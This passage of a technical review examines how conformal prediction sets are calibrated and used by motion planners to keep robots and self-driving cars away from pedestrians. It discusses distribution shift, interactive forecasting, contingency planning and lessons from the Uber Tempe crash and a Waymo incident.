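The adjustment improved coverage for every forecaster, but none reached 90 per cent. This may be partly because it averages all misses so far, so each new miss has less effect as the record grows. With LaneGCN, ordinary split conformal prediction with a fixed multiplier reached only 40 per cent coverage. I would expect a much smaller drop between two parts of the same dataset, so something besides a change in traffic, such as overfitting, probably affected the scores. The update also uses each vehicle's true future trajectory before the next prediction, but a car on the road would have to wait to observe it.

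### Allowing for a bounded change

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the sets in advance so that they remain valid for every distribution of scores within a chosen distance of the calibration data. This distance is often measured by total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. If 8 per cent of the people outside the school are running and the rest walk like the students in the calibration data, the distance is at most 0.08.

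A disc that covers 98 per cent of cases on the campus then covers at least 98 − 8 = 90 per cent outside the school, wherever the runners go. In general, for a distance of at most ε, the engineer replaces the target 1 − δ with 1 − δ + ε. With 99 calibration cases, the engineer then uses the 98th smallest score instead of the 90th. If the errors are Gaussian, this increases the disc's area by 70 per cent. If ε reaches 0.1, no finite disc is enough, because a tenth of the people could be anywhere.

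Some versions use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which depends on how much more likely each outcome has become. If the divergence is at most 0.05, a set must cover about 97 per cent under the old distribution to guarantee 90 per cent under the new one. The divergence is infinite if the new crowd does anything that had zero probability in the old one, so no finite bound allows for a change from students who never run to children who do.

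The mathematics is sound, but the bound is hard to know in practice. To measure how far the school differs from the campus, the engineer needs recordings from the school, and she could use those to calibrate again. A hundred independent cases would show the share of people outside the old discs to within about 3 percentage points, but they would also be enough to calibrate an ordinary 90 per cent set. Without any recordings, the bound is a guess. An engineer with data from many places could use the largest difference between them as the bound, but this assumes that the next place will not differ by more than that. For people who react to the vehicle, the recordings would also have to show them near a vehicle that already uses the new planner.

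### Forecasts that take the car into account

Another approach is to include the car in the forecast. *SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the forecaster the past states of both car and pedestrian, and calibrates on joint recordings of the two. The score is the largest one-step error in each recording. The car then avoids the predicted region using a control barrier function, a rule that changes its intended speed only as much as needed to keep a minimum distance.

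The key assumption is that the pedestrian's next movement depends only on her current position, the car's current position and the car's current speed. If this holds, a new planner changes which situations come up but not how she responds to a given situation.

The test used a simulated zebra crossing with one pedestrian, a car that drives straight ahead, and a new decision every 0.1 seconds. Over 100,000 runs, a car with no safety control hit the pedestrian in 11.2 per cent. Using the same barrier function without a calibrated region around the forecast barely reduced collisions, to 10.8 per cent. With the region, collisions fell to 4.2 per cent at a failure probability of 0.5, 2.0 per cent at 0.25 and 1.6 per cent at 0.15.

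Wang and colleagues divide each of these rates by the original 11.2 per cent and point out that 14.5 per cent of the original collisions remain, which is below the permitted 15 per cent. But their theorem limits the share of all cases that become unsafe, not the share of collisions that remain, so this close match is a coincidence.

A bigger weakness is that all the calibration data come from cars moving at constant speed, while the controlled car slows down. Even if pedestrians respond to each situation as before, slowing down changes the mix of situations, so the largest prediction error in a run may have a different distribution. The method probably worked in the simulation because the pedestrian's random movement had the same spread everywhere. Real people also notice braking and may respond to it in ways that recordings of constant-speed cars don't capture.

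The 2026 paper from the same group addresses this change in the mix of situations. Its forecaster takes the car's planned speeds as an input, so each candidate plan gets its own forecast. The engineer divides the possible situations into small regions and calibrates each one separately. The method assumes that the error distributions for any two situations in a region differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. For a region of width Δ, robust conformal prediction with ε = LΔ then gives a valid bound, as long as LΔ is smaller than δ.

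The planner still has to deal with the circle, because the size of the sets depends on the plan. It does so in two loops:

1. Start with a cautious plan and look up the error bounds for its region.
2. Keep these bounds fixed and find a better plan.
3. Look up the bounds for the new plan.
4. If the new plan violates its own bounds, go back to the previous plan and stop.
5. Otherwise repeat, until the bounds stop shrinking or the plan stops improving noticeably.

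Every plan the car follows is therefore safe under the bounds computed for that same plan. This removes the circular dependence between plans and bounds in the calculation, provided that the forecaster has correctly learned how people respond to planned speeds.

Wang and colleagues compared this planner with adaptive conformal prediction at a simulated crossing where pedestrians react to the car. The target coverage was 85 per cent, and each figure in the table comes from 200 runs.

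| Pedestrians | Success, adaptive | Success, new planner | Average speed, adaptive | Average speed, new planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 99.5% | 9.6 m/s | 12.5 m/s |
| 5 | 92.5% | 99.5% | 7.0 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| 9 | 93.5% | 100% | 6.4 m/s | 7.4 m/s |

The new planner was safer and faster because it could prepare for a reaction instead of waiting for errors to appear. In a second version with wind resistance, both planners succeeded in every run and the new one was again faster. Its calculations took 98 to 117 milliseconds, about as long as the 100 milliseconds between decisions. With L, the allowance for change, set to zero, which leaves ordinary calibration in each region, around 3.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Raising L cut this to 0.3 per cent.

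Knowing the bound therefore requires knowing L. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating L from operating data or deriving it from physical limits on movement. They acknowledge that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing, and propose using the largest local value of L there. I doubt that this works at a true tipping point. If a pedestrian waits for a car travelling at 6 metres a second but crosses in front of one travelling at 5.9, the prediction errors may have completely different distributions on either side of the switch, and no finite L can describe the jump. Any region containing the tipping point, where the danger is greatest, would then need an infinite prediction set.

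Prashar's (2024) master's thesis at TU Delft, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, enlarges the sets only when a conformal test flags a road user whose behaviour departs from the training data. The planner then switches to robust sets, based on a KL bound, for that road user alone, so the sets around everyone else stay small. It estimates the bound while driving, using a model in which interaction grows stronger as the vehicle and the road user get closer. Prashar reports better safety with less caution in simulations with other vehicles. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated bound, and vehicles in lanes have fewer ways to react than people on foot.

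### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

An engineer can repeatedly recalibrate the prediction sets on pedestrians' reactions to the car's latest plan, hoping that the sets converge, instead of bounding the reaction. Suppose people move more predictably when the car leaves them more room, so that if the car uses discs with a radius of q metres, a radius of 1.5 − 0.5q metres would be enough for 90 per cent coverage.

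The engineer first records people near a car that uses no discs, and gets a radius of 1.5 metres. Once the car uses discs of that radius, they are too large, because 0.75 metres would be enough. The engineer recalibrates to 0.75 metres, but people become less predictable when the car leaves them so little room, so the next round gives 1.13 metres. Later rounds give 0.94 and 1.03 metres, and the radius settles at 1 metre, which is the right size for how people behave around a car that uses discs of that radius.

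The radius settles because each change in it changes the required radius by only half as much. If an extra metre of radius reduced the required radius by 1.2 metres, every round would overshoot by more than the last. Moving only halfway to the new radius each time would prevent this. If larger discs made people less predictable, so that each extra metre of radius increased the required radius by 1.2 metres, the radius would diverge even with smaller steps.

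In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm that runs the planner, records how everyone moves, recalibrates, takes a weighted average of the old and new radii, and repeats until the radii barely change. They prove that it converges to a single stable state if the reaction to a change is always smaller than the change itself, as in the first example.

The tests used simulated vehicles that cross a small circle and avoid each other. In the two-vehicle tests, only one vehicle used prediction sets, which were allowed to miss up to 15 per cent of the time. In the three-vehicle tests, all the vehicles used them, and the limit was 10 per cent. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs with a collision, the share of predictions that missed, and the share of runs that reached the goal in time without a collision.

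| Method | Two vehicles | Three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No sets | 43% / – / 57% | 35% / – / 25% |
| One calibration | 0% / 0.3% / 91% | 2.3% / 40% / 89% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% / 12% / 97% | 1.0% / 11% / 88% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% / 4% / 97% | 0% / 7% / 97% |

With one calibration, the effect of a reaction was unpredictable. The sets were far too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in a standstill. With three vehicles, the same procedure missed 40 per cent of the time instead of 10. An engineer who had seen only the two-vehicle result might have concluded that reactions make the sets safer.

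Repeated calibration over four rounds came much closer to the target with the same total number of recordings. But for three vehicles, the sets had only seemed to settle, and they began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran further rounds without retraining the forecaster. Their convergence proof also assumes that the vehicles' movements change smoothly with the radius, and a pedestrian's decision to go first or wait is again the obvious exception.

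A more basic obstacle on a real street is that the first round runs the planner without any sets, and 43 per cent of such runs ended in a collision. An engineer could begin with very large discs and reduce them gradually, or do the early rounds in simulation, but a simulation needs a model of how people react, which the engineer lacks. Each round also needs new recordings, 250 in these tests, and people's habits may change in the meantime as they get used to the car.

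### Switching to the worst case

A planner can also stop using the forecast when the situation looks unfamiliar. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) present one such planner, SODA-MPC, in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*. Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions. Widely scattered predictions suggest that the movement is unfamiliar.

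Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold. The calibration data contain one randomly chosen moment from each of 100 recorded crossings, and the threshold is the 97th smallest scatter value among these moments. By the rank argument, a familiar movement has about a 4 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm.

Without an alarm, the car plans around the average of the ten predictions. After an alarm, it stops using them and avoids the reachable set, which is everywhere the pedestrian could get to at top speed. Contreras and colleagues assume a top speed of 4.5 metres a second, so a pedestrian in the middle of their 7.2-metre-wide road could reach either edge in 0.8 seconds, and the car usually cannot pass.

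SODA-MPC was tested in 20 simulations based on recorded pedestrians. In ten, the pedestrian followed the recording. In the other ten, the pedestrian followed it for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car at top speed. SODA-MPC had no collisions and got past the pedestrian in 60 per cent of the ordinary runs. The conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues got past in the same share of ordinary runs, but it did not avoid collisions with the running pedestrian, because its calibration data contained no similar behaviour. A planner that always used reachable sets avoided every collision but never reached its destination.

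The detector raised false alarms in 12 of 270 checks, or 4.4 per cent, close to the intended rate. It recognised the attack in 210 of 230 checks, or 91.3 per cent. All 20 failures came in the first two checks after the pedestrian started to run, so the car lost around half a second in each trial. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres a second and a pedestrian running towards it at 4.5 get about 7 metres closer. The reachable set guarantees safety only if the car still has room to stay out of it when the detector raises the alarm.

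Contreras and colleagues also tried the detector with Trajectron++ on recorded street traffic. They flagged a pedestrian if the detector's score exceeded the threshold at any moment in her path. This caught 92 per cent of 230 altered paths, but it also flagged 14 per cent of 6,230 ordinary ones, since a longer path gives more chances for a false alarm. On a busy street, a car that treated one in seven ordinary pedestrians as possible attackers would stop constantly.

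The conformal guarantee limits how often false alarms occur, but not how often unusual behaviour is missed. Ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong forecast, and comparing their forecasts would then not reveal the error. Someone who runs at a car is also much easier to spot than someone who walks normally to the kerb and then turns.

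## How a motion planner uses prediction sets

A prediction set prevents collisions only if a planner keeps the robot out of it. Lindemann and colleagues do this with model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC planner optimises the robot's controls for the next few seconds, applies only the first of them, then observes the pedestrians again and replans.

### The planning problem

Let p(t) be the robot's planned position at step t, ŷ_j(t) the forecast position of person j, and C(t) the conformal radius for that step. The safety distance ε has to include the size of both bodies. The planner then solves this problem:

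minimise J(x, u), a cost such as the remaining distance to the goal

subject to

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), so the robot moves only as its steering and acceleration allow
- |p(t) − ŷ_j(t)| ≥ ε + C(t) for every person j and every step t up to the planning horizon
- limits on the controls u and on where the robot may go

Suppose ε is 0.8 metres, and the radius grows from 0.2 metres at the first step to 1.3 metres at the last. The robot must then plan to stay at least 1 metre from a woman's first forecast position and at least 2.1 metres from her last.

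This problem is hard to solve exactly because the region outside a disc is not convex. A robot can pass a person on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes runs into the person. For the problem to be convex, the clearance function would have to be concave in the robot's position, and the distance from a person is not. Lindemann and colleagues mistakenly list a convex clearance function among the conditions for a convex problem. Their tests use a general non-linear solver, which may choose the longer way round or miss a plan that exists. The safety proof requires only that the plan meet the constraints, so it also holds for the longer route.

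### From coverage to a bound on collisions

Suppose everyone stays inside their discs at every step, so |y_j(t) − ŷ_j(t)| ≤ C(t) for the true positions y_j(t). By the triangle inequality,

|p(t) − y_j(t)| ≥ |p(t) − ŷ_j(t)| − |y_j(t) − ŷ_j(t)| ≥ (ε + C(t)) − C(t) = ε.

The robot can therefore come closer than ε to someone only if at least one person leaves a disc at some step. If the discs contain everyone's whole path with a probability of at least 1 − δ, then

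P(robot closer than ε to anyone at any step) ≤ P(anyone outside a disc at any step) ≤ δ.

The actual collision rate is usually well below δ, because most misses are harmless. A person may leave her disc on the side away from the robot, or while the robot is far away.

The proof assumes that the robot's movements do not change how people walk. The interactive planner of Wang and colleagues tries to avoid this assumption. The proof also needs calibration data that match conditions on the street. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to generate synthetic data for the conditions the robot observes, then plan around robust conformal sets built from those data.

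### Why replanning needs less room

A robot that makes one plan at the start and follows it to the end has to avoid discs drawn in advance for the whole trip. If the radius grows by 10 centimetres per step, the disc for 20 steps ahead has a radius of 2 metres. A robot that replans starts with the same large disc, but when that moment is only one step away, the radius is 10 centimetres.

Replanning also means that the proof depends only on the next-step discs, because the robot carries out only the first move of each plan. The union bound covers all the next-step discs of a trip together, so the limit of δ holds for the whole trip, provided that the planner finds a plan every time.

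This proof does not use the later discs, so a planner that looked only one step ahead would have the same guarantee. However, it might follow a wall until a group of people blocked its way out. Planning further ahead makes such traps less likely, but going too far makes the planner less efficient, because forecasts get worse and their discs take up more of the street.

### Two tests in simulation

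In the first test, a robot had 2.5 seconds to reach a goal among three pedestrians from the ORCA simulator. Lindemann and colleagues trained Social-LSTM on 2,000 recordings, calibrated the discs on another 2,000 and tested them on 500. All three pedestrians stayed inside the discs drawn at the start in 498 of the 500 test recordings, or 99.6 per cent, against a target of 95 per cent. The union bound typically produces coverage above the target.

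The average cost was 414 for the fixed plan and 367 with replanning. The cost adds up squared speeds, and the robot had the same time to arrive in both cases, so a lower cost mostly means a shorter route. At a steady speed, this 11 per cent reduction corresponds to a route about 6 per cent shorter. Lindemann and colleagues show that both planners avoided the pedestrians in one example, but do not count collisions over the 500 runs.

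The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians whose starting points, destinations and speeds were random. It used 1,000 recordings for training and 1,500 for calibration. The car planned five seconds ahead and replanned twice a second. It came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance in one of 100 runs, and the limit was five. The next-step discs contained the pedestrians' actual positions in 99.985 per cent of cases. A fixed plan for the whole trip was impossible because the discs for later times left the car no path.

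These runs are encouraging, but the theorem does not strictly cover them. Calibration gives a separate radius for each moment of the trip, even for forecasts that look equally far ahead. Lindemann and colleagues noticed that these radii were similar and used the smallest one throughout. Using the largest would have kept the guarantee, but using the smallest made the disc a little smaller than calibration required at every other moment.

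They also softened the distance constraint by penalizing paths that enter a disc instead of forbidding them. The car in CARLA does not move exactly as the planner's simple vehicle model predicts, so with a strict constraint the planner might sometimes have found no solution. But the proof requires the robot to stay outside the discs, which a soft constraint does not guarantee.

The discs were also calibrated for only 30 decisions, but a 30-second run has 60, so the union bound on the failure rate over the whole run is 10 per cent instead of 5. The 1,500 calibration recordings would have been enough to keep the bound at 5 per cent for all 60 decisions, but each radius would then have been the largest error in the data.

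One violation in 100 runs is also weak evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 5.4 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 5 per cent, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at most one violation in 100 runs.

### When the planner finds no plan

The theorem assumes that a plan exists at every decision, but a crowd can easily prevent this. A new observation can shift a disc onto the robot's planned route, and the optimiser may then find no alternative. In Dixit and colleagues' frisbee tests, the planner found no path in up to a fifth of runs. Contreras and colleagues' fallback avoids everywhere a pedestrian could reach, which leaves the robot even less room.

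*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) solves this for trips with a fixed end time. Its calibration covers all the discs jointly, including those drawn at different times for the same future moment. When they all hold, a person is inside every disc drawn for that moment, so the robot needs to avoid only one of them. If a new disc blocks the planned route, the robot can still use the old disc and follow the rest of its old plan, so a robot that has a plan at the start has one for the whole trip.

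In a simulation with three pedestrians, these regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories and blocked less ground than those of Lindemann and colleagues, which contained 984. Under the rule, however, the planner may rely on an old disc even when it does not overlap the new one. The person cannot be in both discs, so at least one must be wrong, and the newer forecast is probably better.

*CoCoNav*, by Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), lets the optimiser break the constraints and checks its plan afterwards:

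1. Forecast everyone's next 12 positions, and adjust the radius for each step according to recent errors.
2. Find a plan with a penalty for entering the discs, so that the optimiser can always return something.
3. Check whether the plan stays outside all the discs.
4. If it does not, check a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or braking while turning.
5. If none of them passes, brake anyway and record that no move was certified as safe.

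The guarantee limits the share of time steps at which the robot is too close to someone. This share is at most the sum of δ, a remainder that shrinks with time, the share of steps with an undetected person, and the share with no certified move. The remainder shrinks slowly, and is still about 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps if the constant that controls it is set to 1.

Guo and colleagues tested the planner in simulated crowds in a 10 by 10 metre square. People walked towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. They ran ten trials for each combination of pattern and crowd size. The table totals the results for the three patterns and compares the planner with MPPI, which averages many randomly sampled trajectories and gives more weight to those that score better. A trial counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal in time, even after a collision.

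| Pedestrians | CoCoNav, success | CoCoNav, collision | MPPI, success | MPPI, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| 8 | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| 12 | 26 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The adaptive conformal planner of Dixit and colleagues rarely collided but often failed to arrive in time. With eight people walking towards the robot, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. After a change in how people moved, its radii repeatedly became infinite, so the optimiser could not find a solution.

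The robot had a radius of 0.35 metres and each pedestrian 0.25 metres, so they touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. With eight or twelve people, CoCoNav's average closest distance was between 0.52 and 0.64 metres, depending on the pattern. If this is the distance between centres, the collision figures in the table are too low. In a separate test with eight people walking in random directions, CoCoNav collided in 20 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for the adaptive planner.

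That test also shows what each part of the method contributes. With penalties so high that they acted almost like strict constraints, the robot took 47 seconds. Softer penalties cut this to 27 seconds, and checking the plans afterwards raised it to 29. The check increased the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres. This is weak evidence that the check improves safety, because a difference that small could be chance if each figure comes from ten trials. CoCoNav also ran on a four-legged robot, whose onboard computer made 50 plans a second.

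Another approach, used in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, is to allow a command only if a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as braking, would still avoid the calibrated regions and end in a safe state. In simulations with falling fixtures and collapsing stacks, 99.3 per cent of runs were safe, compared with 43.3 per cent for a backup method that considered only objects' current positions. Both methods had a backup, so the difference shows the value of predicting the fall. A pedestrian version would also have to allow for people who walk towards a stopped robot.

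### Errors that bring people closer to the robot

Many forecast errors make no difference to safety. Suppose a robot is 5 metres to the left of a woman's forecast position, and she ends up 2 metres to the right of that position. She is then 7 metres from the robot instead of 5. Ordinary calibration still counts the full 2-metre error and enlarges the disc in every direction.

Shin, Lee and Yang (2025), in *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, measure errors from the robot's viewpoint. For a position x where the robot might be, let d(x, Ŷ) be the distance to the nearest forecast position and d(x, Y) the distance to the nearest true one. The score is

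s(x) = max(0, d(x, Ŷ) − d(x, Y)).

The score is zero for the robot on the woman's left. For a robot 5 metres to the right of her forecast position, the true distance is 3 metres, so the score is 2. Errors about distant people also don't affect the score as long as someone else is nearer. If two pedestrians swap places, the forecast for each may be off by metres, but the score is zero everywhere.

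The robot-centred score s(x) is never larger than the usual score, which is the largest forecast error of anyone in the scene. Let y be the true position of the person nearest to x. The distance from x to the nearest forecast position is at most |x − y| plus that person's forecast error. Subtracting |x − y| shows that s(x) is at most that person's error, and therefore at most the usual score. With the same data and the same δ, the robot can use at least as much ground as before. But Shin and colleagues adapt δ separately for each position, so this comparison may not hold at every moment of a run.

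Recorded pedestrians from the ZARA2 scene illustrate the problem. Harmless forecast errors made the ordinary adaptive discs grow, and the planned detour grew longer. In another example, a pedestrian abruptly changed speed. The ordinary safe area shrank on all sides, while the robot-centred one shrank only on the side where the error was dangerous. Computing a radius for every position would be too slow, so the planner considers a limited number of control inputs. In tests on densely populated recordings, it was reportedly less cautious at the desired level of safety.

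A guarantee that holds for each position separately may not hold for the position the planner chooses. Suppose a crowd has 20 gaps that will all close, and each forecast wrongly shows one random gap as open. The forecast is wrong about any particular gap only 5 per cent of the time, so calibration with δ at 0.1 adds no margin there. But the planner looks for an open gap, and the one it finds is always the one the forecast has wrong. Discs around people avoid this problem because whenever everyone is inside their disc, every position outside the discs is safe, whichever one the planner chooses. Shin and colleagues prove a long-run safety guarantee for their planner, but such a proof has to account for the planner's choice as well as the errors at fixed positions.

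### Calibrating the whole map of clearances

Shin, Ra and Yang (2026), in *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning*, calibrate all positions together. Their planner, FCP-MPC, works with a distance field, which gives the distance from every point on the map to the nearest obstacle. It subtracts an error allowance E(x) from the predicted distance at each point. The robot may use the points where

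d(x, Ŷ) − E(x) ≥ ε.

The allowance is calibrated to be large enough at every point simultaneously, so it covers any route through the permitted area, however the planner found it.

A single allowance for the whole map would leave little more free ground than discs around people. The predicted distance exceeds the true distance most at a position where someone actually stands. The true distance there is zero, so the excess is the distance from that person to the nearest forecast. The largest error on the map is therefore the largest of these distances, which is the same margin the discs would need. To leave more free ground, E(x) has to vary across the map.

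Calibrating thousands of map points separately would be impractical, but errors at neighbouring points are closely related. FCP-MPC therefore uses principal component analysis to describe each error map as a weighted sum of a few typical patterns, which reduces the map to a short list of weights. The method fits a Gaussian mixture to these lists, uses conformal prediction to find a region that contains a new list with the desired probability, and converts that region into an error allowance for every map point. This works only if the patterns capture nearly all of the error, as they did in Shin, Ra and Yang's data.

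Most of this computation happens before the robot moves. During the run, the planner updates only a short vector, so its computing time hardly depends on the number of obstacles. The tests used ETH-UCY pedestrians and a simulated drone among up to 280 moving obstacles. FCP-MPC reached goals in cases where ordinary and robot-centred conformal planners were too cautious or too slow.

*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) sorts obstacles by estimated collision risk to save computing time. Different risk levels get different forecasters, and obstacles with negligible risk get a constant-velocity forecast and no constraint in the plan. This leaves the planner with fewer people to avoid, but if it wrongly rates someone's risk as negligible, no constraint keeps the robot away from that person.

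### Choosing when to pass

A robot often needs to wait instead of making a detour, because the ground a pedestrian is about to cross will be free again once she has passed. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) plan over both places and times. Suppose the pedestrian blocks a spot from 1.6 to 3.6 seconds from now. A planner that treats every time step separately has to consider the spot at 12 different times over 4.8 seconds, but Liang and colleagues store only two safe intervals for it, one before she passes and one after.

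They also give each place and time a confidence level instead of marking it as safe or unsafe. The level is the share of calibration cases in which the largest forecast error was no greater than the distance from that place to the nearest forecast position. If a place is 1.3 metres from the nearest forecast position and 90 of 99 calibration errors were at most 1.3 metres, its confidence level is 90/99, or 91 per cent. This slightly overstates the guarantee, which is 90/100, but the difference is negligible with thousands of calibration cases.

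The planner can accept lower confidence at some moments than at others. By the union bound, the probability that the whole route is safe is at least 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities at each moment. For example, if the confidence is 99 per cent at each of twelve moments, the whole route is safe with a probability of at least 88 per cent. The bound can fail if the planner picks the confidence levels after seeing the forecasts. It might accept 90 per cent mainly in confusing scenes, where discs that contain the pedestrian 90 per cent of the time across all scenes do so less often.

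A second planner by Liang and colleagues builds routes from random samples and requires less confidence further ahead. If the level falls evenly from 99 to 90 per cent over 12 steps, the bound for the complete plan is only 34 per cent. The later part of the plan is therefore a rough guide, but the robot follows only the first segment before replanning. In a simulation with three moving obstacles, this planner avoided a collision that occurred when the search ignored the conformal discs. Liang and colleagues present such runs as illustrations and do not measure success or collision rates.

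### Planning for several possible paths

If a prediction set has several pieces, the simplest choice is to avoid all of them by applying the distance constraint to every predicted path of every person. The proof hardly changes, because a person inside the set is inside at least one disc at each step, and the triangle inequality applies to that disc. With five people, 20 paths each and 12 steps, the optimiser must satisfy 1,200 distance constraints.

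The robot-centred score of Shin and colleagues extends to this case. If Ŷ contains every predicted position, the distance from a position x to Ŷ is the distance from x to the nearest predicted position. For one person, the score is then never larger than the PCP score, which is the distance from her actual position to the nearest predicted one.

Avoiding every piece of the prediction set can still be too cautious, because the plan doesn't account for what the car will observe in the next second. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres a second towards a woman at the kerb, and it would have to stop within 18 metres if she crossed. A plan that avoids both of her possible paths, crossing and staying on the pavement, has to stop the car whichever she takes. If the car brakes at a constant rate, it has to start slowing now at 1.8 metres per second squared.

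Branch MPC, also called contingency planning, plans one first move for the car and a separate continuation for each path. If the woman's choice will be clear in 0.8 seconds, the car can keep its speed until then, travelling 6.4 metres. If she crosses, it brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared and stops in the remaining 11.6 metres. If she stays, it drives on without losing time.

In symbols, the planner chooses a sequence of controls u_k for each predicted path k, whose probability is q_k:

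minimise Σ_k q_k J(u_k), with all the u_k equal for the first m steps

During these m steps, the car must avoid the discs around all the paths. After that, each continuation must avoid only the discs around its own path. Wrong probabilities can make the first move inefficient, because the car prepares too much for the wrong future, but they do not remove any constraint.

For these continuations, the engineer must calibrate with the stricter score, which does not allow switching between predicted paths. The car also has to recognise the right path when the plan branches. If the sets miss 10 per cent of the time and the car picks the wrong branch 2 per cent of the time, the union bound on the failure rate is 12 per cent.

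If her choice is still unclear after 0.8 seconds, the car has to delay the decision or brake as if she were crossing. If it delays for another 0.4 seconds at full speed, it would then need to brake at 3.8 metres per second squared. If it delays for another 0.8 seconds, it would need to brake at 6.2, which is close to an emergency stop.

The number of branches also multiplies with each additional pedestrian. If five people each have two possible paths, there are 32 combinations, and the planner needs a continuation for each one it treats separately. A forecaster that predicts joint futures for the whole scene can reduce this to one branch per joint future, provided that the calibration requires a single joint future to fit all the pedestrians.

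## Whether coverage makes a vehicle or robot safe

The safety proof for the planner of Lindemann and colleagues rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The vehicle detects and correctly locates every person it could hit.
2. The new situation is exchangeable with the calibration data.
3. The prediction sets contain everyone's whole path with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
4. The planner always finds a plan that stays outside the sets.
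5. The vehicle follows that plan.
6. Therefore, the probability of a collision is at most δ.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. Conformal prediction can establish the coverage premise, but only for people the vehicle has detected and in situations that resemble the calibration data. The other premises need separate support. Even if all the premises are true, δ may still be too large.

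### A pedestrian the software kept losing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

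| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stands still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stands still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stands still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stands still, partly in the car's lane |
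| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it lost track of Herzberg's movement. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had classified them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their speed.

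Herzberg kept walking across the road, but the forecasts showed her either standing still or moving along it. If she walked at 1.4 metres a second, the forecast made 4.2 seconds before impact was off by almost 6 metres when the car hit her. A disc with a 1.3-metre radius around that forecast position would not have contained her.

To include detection and tracking failures in the calibration, an engineer must compute the scores by comparing the software's own detections and tracks with true positions from an independent source, such as hand-labelled recordings. Every lost track produces a large score, and every person the software misses gets an infinite one. The coverage guarantee then includes detection errors, but it still allows a share δ of cases to fail. If the software loses track of one person in 100, a 95 per cent prediction set can stay small and miss everyone whose track was lost.

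Repairing the tracker is the better remedy. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That would have been early enough, because with 3.9 seconds left the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, far below its emergency limit of 7.

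### People behind parked cars

Even a perfect tracker cannot follow a pedestrian hidden from its sensors. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child at once and braked from about 27 kilometres an hour to under 10 before contact. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation and noted that the collision happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

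A car approaching at 25 kilometres an hour would have stopped within the same distance under the same braking. Stopping in time therefore depended on the speed chosen before the child was visible, when there was no track to build a prediction set around.

Calibrating prediction sets for hidden people does not ensure that the sets include those who step into view. If someone steps out from behind one parked car in 1,000, an empty set behind every parked car has 99.9 per cent coverage, even though it misses everyone who steps out.

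Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, instead assume that someone may be hiding in any region the sensors cannot see. Their safety filter sits between the planner and the controls and works as follows:

1. Find the regions where an undetected person or vehicle could be.
2. For each moment s seconds ahead, enlarge these regions by vs + r, where v is the highest possible speed of a hidden person or vehicle and r allows for body sizes and measurement errors.
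3. Simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, from the robot's current state.
4. Check that the manoeuvre stays outside the enlarged regions and ends in a state that will remain safe.
5. Change the planner's command as little as possible while keeping the backup manoeuvre available.

If a person could be hiding 2 metres from the car's path and can run at 3 metres a second, she could be in front of the car in 0.67 seconds. Even if the car reacts instantly, braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop it within that time only if it is travelling at 17 kilometres an hour or less.

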